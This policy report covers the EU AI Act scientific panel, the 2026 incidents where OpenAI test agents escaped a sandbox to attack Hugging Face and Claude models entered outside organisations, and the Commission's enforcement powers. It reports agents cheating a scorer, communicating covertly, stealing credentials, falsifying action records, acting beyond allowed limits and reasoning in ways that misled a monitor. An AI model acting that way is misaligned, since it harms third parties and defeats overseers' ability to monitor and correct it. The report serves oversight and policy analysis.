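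2. Members can begin preparing an alert at any time on their own initiative. The alert must give a contact at the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. It can include information that the experts gathered themselves.

3. A simple majority of the members must approve it, which means 31 if all 60 seats are filled. An expert who does not take part therefore has the same effect as one who votes against. The panel can soften this in its rules of procedure, since the regulation provides for votes by "silence procedure", in which a member who raises no objection counts as agreeing.

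4. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure channel, where it can later correct or withdraw it.

5. The AI Office has two weeks to process the alert. It may ask for more information first, and the two weeks do not start until the alert is complete, so in practice the decision could take longer. It must then either use the Commission's powers over the provider or close the alert.

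6. If the Office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board. The panel's secretariat also appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures.

A majority of the panel can therefore make the AI Office consider a danger, but can't make it investigate. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, and the regulation doesn't require the Office to explain itself if it closes one. This is odd, because the Office must state its reasons when it turns down a national authority's request for help or the panel's request for a company's documents, and an alert from 31 experts is surely more serious than either.

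There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, of 25 November 2026, describes the panel's work since early October and mentions none. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where they contain trade secrets or touch the EU's strategic interests, but it does not mention alerts by name. The panel could therefore have sent an alert that the AI Office closed without the public knowing.

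The lack of a known alert is also weaker evidence against the panel than it may seem. Alerts would have mattered most in the year before August 2026, when the Commission had few other ways to act. The Commission can now question a company without an alert, as it did after the summer's break-ins, which both companies had announced themselves. An alert would be more useful for a danger the AI Office had missed, such as a very capable model below the compute threshold.

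### What it cannot do

The Commission, not the panel, has the power to fine a company, to order it to change or withdraw a model, and to enter a laboratory and examine a model there.

The panel can't demand information directly from a provider. The experts must ask the AI Office to have the Commission request it. Only an appointed rapporteur can make this request, and at least a third of the members must authorise it. The rapporteur must show that the panel can't do its task without the information and that it is asking for no more than it needs. The AI Office then weighs these reasons against the company's interest in protecting its secrets.

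| What the experts want | Support needed among 60 members | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A public hearing with outside parties | 3 | The chair, who may ask the secretariat to organise it |
| Documents from a company | 20, plus an appointed rapporteur | The AI Office, then the Commission |
| A qualified alert | 31 | The panel, but the AI Office decides what follows |

Only the rapporteur and the contributors may see the requested documents, and only for a limited time. If a rapporteur reads a company's internal test results and concludes that its model is dangerous, at least 31 members must still approve the alert, and up to 57 of the 60 will not have seen the evidence. They would have to trust their colleagues' account of it or rely on what is already public. Only a rapporteur, whom the Commission appoints, may request documents, so an expert who starts work on an alert alone cannot request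 them.

Under these rules, the panel will usually know about as much as a well-read outsider, except where the AI Office chooses to tell it more. The rules have a reasonable purpose, since companies would resist handing over security details that 60 people at dozens of institutions could read, and a leak could help the attackers the Act is supposed to guard against.

### What it has done so far

The panel held its first regular meeting online. On 9 October 2026, the day of Virkkunen's Reuters interview, it held a special meeting with her about models that had escaped their developers' control. The experts also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, and how easily people can still monitor what advanced models are doing.

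After that meeting, the panel made its first known contribution to enforcement by supplying questions for the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. The Commission's account does not separate the panel's questions from the Office's own, so it's hard to judge how much the experts improved the requests. Still, the panel contributed at a useful stage, because a company can answer a vague question accurately and reveal very little.

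The panel met in person for the first time at its second regular meeting, held on 23 November in Brussels with some members online. The AI Office reported on its first enforcement actions and on where it wanted scientific help, and invited members to propose topics of their own. In the afternoon the experts discussed the scope of their initial work in five areas: evaluations; cyber risk; harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks (those arising from how people and institutions use AI); chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control.

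Apart from evaluations, these areas closely match the four risks that every company must examine under the Code of Practice. This choice makes sense if the panel's job is to help officials judge the companies' reports. But the experts were still deciding what to work on almost six months after their appointment, and the Commission mentions no finished recommendation in its account.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in by 21 September, according to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its job is easier in one respect, since it writes for the public and does not have to prepare for disputes with companies that may end in court. Still, its part-time experts had publicly assessed one of the incidents more than two weeks before the EU panel held its special meeting.

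### Does the panel strengthen oversight?

The main argument for the panel is its expertise. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Sixty specialists, some of them leading researchers in their field, add greatly to the expertise that unit can draw on. They can point out a badly designed test or a technique the company should have tried.

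The panel has less capacity than 60 full-time staff because its members have other jobs. If each gave it two days a month, which is only a guess, they would provide 120 working days a month, equivalent to about six full-time employees. The Commission pays members only when it has appointed them as rapporteur or contributor for a task that the AI Office requested. For other work, including alerts they prepare on their own initiative, they receive travel expenses at most. Busy academics may well put these alerts last, although they are the panel's most independent activity.

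Expertise also can't make up for missing data. In November, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarised an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society organisations, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argued that the EU needs to be able to verify what companies report about compute and test results. Panel members could design such checks and, if the Commission appointed them as evaluators, carry them out. They couldn't begin on their own, because the data and access come through the AI Office.

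The rules protect the experts from the companies more thoroughly than from the Commission. The Commission chose the experts, formally appoints their chair, assigns their tasks and can dismiss them for breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality. Its AI Office also runs the panel's secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. But Article 68 forbids the experts to take instructions from anyone, and the AI Office must report regularly to the AI Board on the panel's requests for documents and what the Office decides. Governments would therefore notice if the Office kept refusing, though the public might not.

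Confidentiality makes this worse, because members may not reveal confidential information they learn through the panel, even if they think the AI Office has made a serious mistake. They can still speak about AI risk in general, and people would listen to well-known researchers. But if the Office closed an alert that relied on a company's internal documents, the experts could not publish that evidence to show why they disagreed.

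Virkkunen claimed only that the panel's recommendations would inform regulators, and despite these limits the panel will probably make the AI Office better at its job. It offers much less protection if the Office itself is the problem, for example if officials are too slow or unwilling to confront a large company. The experts could then vote for an alert, wait two weeks and receive no explanation.

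## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did this to help themselves cheat on the test.

Both companies have published detailed accounts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main outside check on them. Two of the researchers work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and examined the records of about 1,300 agents. OpenAI set the period they could study and could redact what they wrote.

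### The test and the two models

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use a specific software flaw to retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI runs tests like this before releasing a model to find out how dangerous it could be and what safeguards it needs. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop customers from using the models for hacking, much as the EU's Code of Practice asks.

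The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's latest publicly available model at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). The other was a research prototype of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few employees used it, and OpenAI never meant to release it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the prototype powered about 95% of the agents and Sol about 5%.

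Sol played a small part in the incident. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says that one Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server and another copied private data into a public dataset. The incident therefore involved a model already on sale, although the copies being tested lacked its usual safeguards.

### How the agents reached Hugging Face

The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could fetch software from a shared internal service. In May, during training, an agent that was missing a file it needed left a note there asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, so the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart. By 26 May, some of them were also using a flaw in the service to reach the internet.

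On 4 July they used the service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day and soon had a new board. By 13 July about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They got in using login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and previously unknown flaws in the company's own systems.

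| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and others reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; OpenAI staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the crash |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents regain internet access |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
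| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose AI carried it out |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | An alarm at OpenAI leads staff to agents inside the company's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test |
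| 21 July | OpenAI admits its involvement publicly |
| Late July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish their reports |

In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single server to controlling several groups of servers. According to OpenAI's report, they ran their own commands on 41 servers and completely controlled at least one of them. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

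The agents did little damage with this access. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face also found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its platform. The damage was limited mostly because the agents had a narrow aim. An ordinary criminal could have done much more harm with the credentials they already held.

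Besides breaking into Hugging Face, the agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service, and used it as a base. They also got into OpenAI's research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that was monitoring them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Who noticed

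Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. The company reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that its own AI-based monitoring detected it. When staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Staff instead used an open-weight model, which they could run on their own machines. They closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement. By then the attack was already fading, since many of the agents had stopped running early on 12 July, probably because a process at OpenAI had ended them.

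OpenAI's first public statement was more favourable to the company than later evidence supports. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team had raised an alarm about activity inside OpenAI on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face went public about the attack. Staff connected the two only on 20 July, when they found stolen Hugging Face credentials, asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and learned that it had already replaced some after the attack.

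### What the agents wanted

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Hugging Face and OpenAI had both said at first that the agents were trying to steal the answers. But Wijk and colleagues report that within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. The agents had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag.

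The two explanations overlap. Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 showed interest in solutions or other agents' records. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that had taken part in the attack, to sort these motives. They did not have time to check its work closely and warn that it may contain errors.

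The agents were also wrong about the scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version checked only the flag. The agents could have submitted the answers they already had, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

The agents went to such lengths partly because much of the test may be impossible. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to end up on the board.

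Their training had encouraged this kind of behaviour. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a security flaw, used it to copy the original and received a reward for success, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings this way increasingly often over one of the prototype's training runs.

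### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had at least three chances to prevent the attack. The team that saw agents on the internet in late May had the most important facts six weeks before the break-in. On 27 June the people on call traced an alarm to agents that were using the message board to move around the network, but still advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over the shared service. They fixed the flaws they could see, but the managers leading the response did not realise that the agents were communicating or understand what that meant.

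OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post of the same day says they should have. The blog post is more convincing, because by 27 June staff knew that agents in a hacking test were moving around a network they were not supposed to explore. That was reason enough to stop the test while they found out why.

OpenAI already used automatic monitors to read many of its models' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, but it did not run them on these tests, where they might have helped. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but detecting this incident is an easy test because OpenAI had used what it learned from it to improve the monitors.

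### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, shut down the prototype and locked away its weights, the files that contain the trained model. It paused some of the training of its newest models and, according to Axios, delayed the release of its next model, Astra. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still paused.

OpenAI's lasting changes are meant to make escape harder and get staff to react sooner. The company is putting risky tests in stronger sandboxes and adding separate barriers between them and the internet, so that one flaw should no longer be enough for an escape. Monitors must now read the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards. After the most serious alarms, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that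 the alarm is false. Under that rule, they would probably have stopped the test of 27 June.

OpenAI is also changing its training to teach models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. It is too early to say how well this works, and OpenAI says that cheating in pursuit of rewards affects all current leading models.

### Was this a loss of control?

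People can lose control of a model by failing to direct it, correct it or stop it, and OpenAI certainly failed to direct its agents. Their instructions were to use one particular flaw in one program, but they attacked another company. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task, and found none that believed it was allowed. One held back because it thought it should not harm real systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board. A few refused to take part, but none of them alerted a human.

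OpenAI's attempt to correct the problem also failed, since the agents had a way around its repairs of 5 July within days.

Stopping the agents was easier. When Hugging Face cancelled their credentials, some only noted that the credentials no longer worked. Neither OpenAI nor the outside researchers describe any agent resisting a shutdown. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results might help the others cheat. This suggests they were not determined to keep running.

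The incident shows that models will pursue a test score by forbidden means, even when this harms a third party, but not that they will resist when people try to stop them. The difference matters because the first problem is manageable as long as somebody notices it and acts, which nobody at OpenAI did for over a week.

The agents also gained access and developed methods that would help a model that did resist. They created administrator accounts for themselves and worked out ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the agents in the researchers' sample tried falsifying records on a small scale. They did this to fool the scorer, and they rarely wrote about deceiving people. But the researchers could not rule out having missed more serious deception, and OpenAI had not asked them to study whether the agents would behave worse in other circumstances.

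### Warning shot or security failure

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and so does Theo Bearman, an AI researcher whom Common Dreams quotes in support of tighter regulation. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the Centre for European Policy, Küsters stresses that this was a collective of agents that shared what they learned, rather than one rogue machine. He also doubts OpenAI's main remedy, because spotting misbehaviour in one agent's record is much easier than raising the right alarm across millions of agents.

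Others see a more familiar kind of failure. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach writes that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI" and wants to separate what the models did from what the systems around them permitted. A lot of evidence supports this view, including the exposed credentials, the alarm that staff dismissed and OpenAI's later experiments. In those experiments, giving models the instructions and software that customers normally get could reduce their tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

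Schneier, a security expert, also treats the attack as an experiment that got out of the lab, but he doesn't think this excuses anyone. He compares it to the Morris Worm, a program released by a student in 1988 that disrupted much of the early internet. He asks why the authorities are not prosecuting OpenAI under US computer crime law. Alabama's attorney general has since sent the company a subpoena.

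Security failures let the agents out, but they don't explain why hundreds of agents kept attacking a company that many of them had recognised as off limits. A better sandbox would not fix that. People who find the incident alarming are right on this point, even though the agents' goal was trivial.

Outsiders know this much only because OpenAI let researchers see the agents' records. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish such records, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Article 55 already requires incident reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes one that OpenAI filed with the Commission about a separate case from the spring, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki to exchange messages. But both The Next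 Web and Küsters doubt that the reporting requirement covers the attack on Hugging Face, because the prototype behind most of it was never on the market.

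## The Anthropic models that entered three outside organisations

Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests. It found that three of its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. It announced this on 30 July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the main source for the early part of the story.

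Anthropic found a fourth incident in August and described it on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a much longer account in which it also withdrew much of its first explanation of why the models had behaved this way. The usual count is still three, which Constantin (2026) uses in *'AI must remain under human direction'* when describing the "unauthorised access" that the Commission is now asking about.

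### The tests

All four incidents happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a piece of hidden text. Like OpenAI, Anthropic runs such tests before it releases a model. The security company Irregular built the environments for the four exercises.

The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden text. As in OpenAI's test, the filters against hacking were off, though the models had been through Anthropic's usual safety training. The models got into the outside systems by basic means, such as exploiting weak passwords.

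### What the models reached

The September account is more specific about the harm than the July one. These are the consequences in each case:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had the task of attacking a fictional company, failed, and found a real company with nearly the same name. It downloaded the email addresses of the real company's users, read chat histories and deleted a user's account. The model's notes put the number of users at 433. Four separate runs of the test attacked this company.
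- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious piece of software in PyPI, the public library from which most programmers who use the Python language install their tools. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it within the hour. Anthropic believes that they all belonged to security firms that examine new software for threats. One of them leaked its login credentials, and the model used these to enter the firm's live database.
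- An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down on schedule. It went looking for a replacement, got into an unrelated company's system, downloaded files and left behind a script for controlling the machine remotely.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to an outside system in January, changed its settings and read one person's personal information. This is the incident that Anthropic missed in July.

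In July Anthropic had mentioned several hundred rows of data in the first of these cases, but not the deleted account.

It is not publicly known whether any of the affected organisations is in the EU. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reported at the time that Anthropic did not name them, and the company has not given their countries since. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how directly Europeans were affected, although software in a public library can reach a computer anywhere.

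### How Anthropic found out

Anthropic started its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By Friday it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. On Monday it told Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations, and on Thursday 30 July it told the public. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. Reaching the third took longer, but by September Anthropic had notified everyone affected.

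The main problem was the delay before the first search. The public statement came only a week after that search, but the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Each run in the four cases involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so somebody watching would have had time to intervene. Anthropic conceded that monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

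The January incident took even longer to find. Anthropic's first search missed a set of records, which the company came across only in August while preparing material for METR, which had helped investigate OpenAI. It then scanned about 481 million records, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look, and found no further cases as serious as these. Reporting duties like the EU's begin only once a company knows of an incident, so a company that searched less thoroughly would have had less to report. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that finding out about incidents is expensive.

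### Did the models know that the systems were real?

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, "arguably reasonably", and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a flaw in how the model is disposed to act. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased, that they had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they had pursued their task recklessly. Anthropic also regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

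The answer is different for each model. Opus 4.7 knew from the start of its written reasoning that the website was real and had real users, but it wrongly assumed, with hardly any thought, that the company had agreed to take part. Anthropic's researchers replayed sections of the run with changes to see what would have stopped the model. Without changes, it acted against the site in about 69% of replays. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading. A direct prohibition from the operator stopped it entirely.

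Early on, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet was a simulation. The researchers later showed separate copies of the model the same evidence, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly recognised about 1% as real during the incident.

The researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, this time with stronger signs that the target was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when told outright in a message that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

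The internal research model did at least test whether its environment was real, but it wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It stopped much later, when it recognised a real company's name. In July Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. But when the researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases, so it may have stopped by luck the first time.

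Opus 4.6 behaved best in that it tried to abandon the task eight times after accidentally making its own target unreachable. A second configuration error prevented it from quitting, and it then attacked someone else's system without asking whether it was allowed to.

This evidence doesn't settle what a model "believes", or whether the word fits. Replays are artificial, and the models' answers changed with the phrasing of the questions. Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts in Mythos 5's internal activity and found only weak signs of them. Regardless of these uncertainties, the most important result is that Mythos 5 could acknowledge that its target might be real and still carry on.

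### Why this matters for risk controls

If the models had simply been mistaken, a regulator could concentrate on the test environment and ask whether the company had cut the internet connection and given the models accurate instructions. Both are fairly easy to check.

Biased reasoning is harder to control because it can also mislead the people and programs that monitor a model. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. OpenAI's new monitors also read models' reasoning, so a regulator should want to know how well they work when a model reasons its way to a false conclusion about its situation.

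A sealed test environment would have prevented all four incidents, but not a fifth. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges.

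Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed how serious the problem was in Mythos 5, and one of the company's training decisions probably made it worse. Anthropic had trained two versions. It trained one on deliberately impossible tasks, rewarding it only for accepting failure. The version without those tasks scored slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose that version and now calls leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake. An official reading the test results would have seen only a difference within the normal variation between training runs.

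Anthropic thinks a repeat of the incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything and the usual filters are on. It found that the filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. That is more reassuring about customers than about the company's own laboratories and testing partners, which often need to work without those filters.

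### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic admitted in its post of 31 August that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own, while it added more layers. A new program monitors each test as it runs. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests into stronger isolation and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

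Outside testers that use models with reduced safeguards must now accept a set of rules:

- Cut off the internet by default, and verify this before every test.
- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, since models whose task is impossible tend to look elsewhere.
- State what is off limits as an instruction ("You should not access the internet"), because a claim such as "You do not have internet access" may turn out to be false.
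- Monitor the test while it runs, and stop it if the model leaves the permitted area.

These are sensible, and most of them take little effort. In one replay, when its instructions let it abandon a broken task without penalty, the internal research model stopped every time after losing its target.

The effect of training is less certain. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models acted harmfully only when they had correctly concluded that the situation was fake. The true rates are therefore probably lower, but about a third is still high for models meant to be an improvement.

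### The two companies' cases compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | To measure hacking ability | The same, in environments built by an outside partner |
| Point of failure | Agents used flaws in a shared internal service to reach the internet | A configuration error left internet access open |
| Harm | Agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied credentials and private code; they also took over a Modal customer's application | Models copied users' data and deleted an account at one company, entered a security firm's database, and broke into two other outside systems |
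| Detection | Hugging Face noticed the attack; OpenAI later traced it to its own agents | Anthropic found the incidents in its records, months late in some cases |
| Disclosure | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July | Anthropic began notifying organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July; it disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September |
| Changes made | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring of reasoning, a pause in some training | Stronger isolation, live blocking, rules for outside testers, a pause in some training |

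In July Anthropic stressed how its case differed from OpenAI's, and part of that contrast remains accurate. Unlike OpenAI's agents, each Claude model worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence.

Opus 4.7's escape was less dramatic, but it may have done more harm to ordinary people. The model read the chats of people who had no connection to a hacking test, whereas the customer content that OpenAI's agents opened at Hugging Face appeared to relate to such tests.

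Anthropic also tested whether its models would copy the Hugging Face attack in a simplified simulation. None of its released models did. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating copied the attack in 38% of runs. This fits OpenAI's finding that its own training had rewarded similar behaviour, and it suggests that the quality of training tasks deserves as much scrutiny as the isolation of test environments.

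Most of the evidence on Anthropic's case still comes from Anthropic. The company has published the Mythos 5 record for others to study and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and confidential information. METR's researchers had much less access for a separate review in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

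## The Commission's first demands for information

The outside researchers who studied the summer's break-ins saw only what OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to show them, but the European Commission can compel companies to disclose information. Before the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, Virkkunen said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory", according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. By early December the Commission had used the mildest of these powers several times and, as far as the public knows, none of the stronger ones.

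### The powers, from questions to fines

The Commission normally starts by requesting information under Article 91. It can ask a provider for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require the provider to keep, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before the Commission sends the request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

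The first letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. EU competition law uses the same term for a request that a company may leave unanswered, though it risks a fine if it answers falsely. To compel a reply, the Commission has to adopt a formal decision. Article 91 of the AI Act doesn't make this distinction and obliges providers to supply what the Commission asks for. In practice the result may be similar. A company that ignores a request gets another one, and only then faces a fine for not replying, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reports an interview with Virkkunen.

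If a company's answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk at Union level, especially after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel, without having to show that the company's answers were inadequate. The Commission may demand access through an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model, or by other technical means, including the source code. Its draft of the detailed rules also mentioned model weights and hosting infrastructure, according to the law firm CMS. The final version entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

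The type of access matters in these cases because both companies had switched off their hacking filters for the tests, and OpenAI's models broke in far less often under the conditions customers normally get. An official testing the ordinary customer version might see almost none of the behaviour under investigation. To reproduce it, the Office would need a version with reduced safeguards and probably the test environment too.

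Article 93 lets the Commission request measures from a provider and fine a provider that refuses. The Commission can require a provider to meet its documentation duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before it orders a provider to reduce a risk, it must have carried out an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern", so a questionnaire alone isn't enough. The article doesn't attach the same condition to a recall, even though a recall is the harsher measure. A recall without an evaluation would still be hard to defend in court, since any measure has to be necessary and appropriate.

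When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the companies should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly linked this power to specific incidents before. The threat is serious for a model that customers use, but it does not affect the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never sold that prototype and has already shut it down.

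A provider can also avoid an order by offering commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds to act. This would be an obvious option for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have already announced stronger isolation and closer monitoring of their tests. They could not drop those measures later, and the Commission could enforce them without having to establish that the companies had broken the law.

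Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently violated its duties under the Act, failed to answer a request properly, refused access to a model, or ignored a measure under Article 93. Negligence would probably be easier to show than intent. OpenAI has written that early signals should have led it to act sooner, and Anthropic has admitted that it relied largely on one layer of defence.

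Under the rule on improper answers, the Commission could fine a company for giving a misleading account of a break-in in its answers to a questionnaire. It would not have to prove that the break-in violated the Act, only that the request for information was lawful.

### The companies' rights

The Commission may investigate and request measures before it formally opens proceedings, according to the detailed rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It needs to open proceedings only to impose a fine. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and let it reply in writing. The company may also see the Commission's file, though other people's confidential information is protected.

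The draft rules described in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* would give companies at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings and limit their answers to 50 pages. The Commission could reopen a closed case at any time, for example if the measures it had requested did not work, so closure would give little assurance to a company whose models change every few months. The final text may have changed these rules.

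Other decisions, such as an order to restrict a model, come with safeguards from an existing law on product inspections. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the provision that extends Article 18 of that law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, to model providers. The authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and tell the company how to challenge it. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it decides, but in an urgent case, such as a model breaking into hospital computer systems, it can act first and hear the company later.

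The Court of Justice of the European Union can review a fine in full and cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission therefore has to build each case to withstand that review, and it makes sense to get the facts in writing before accusing anyone.

### How large a fine could be

Article 101 caps fines for model providers at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor notes. The Next Web and Euractiv also gave 3%. Reuters' 7% figure comes from Article 99, which caps fines for practices the Act bans at 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher.

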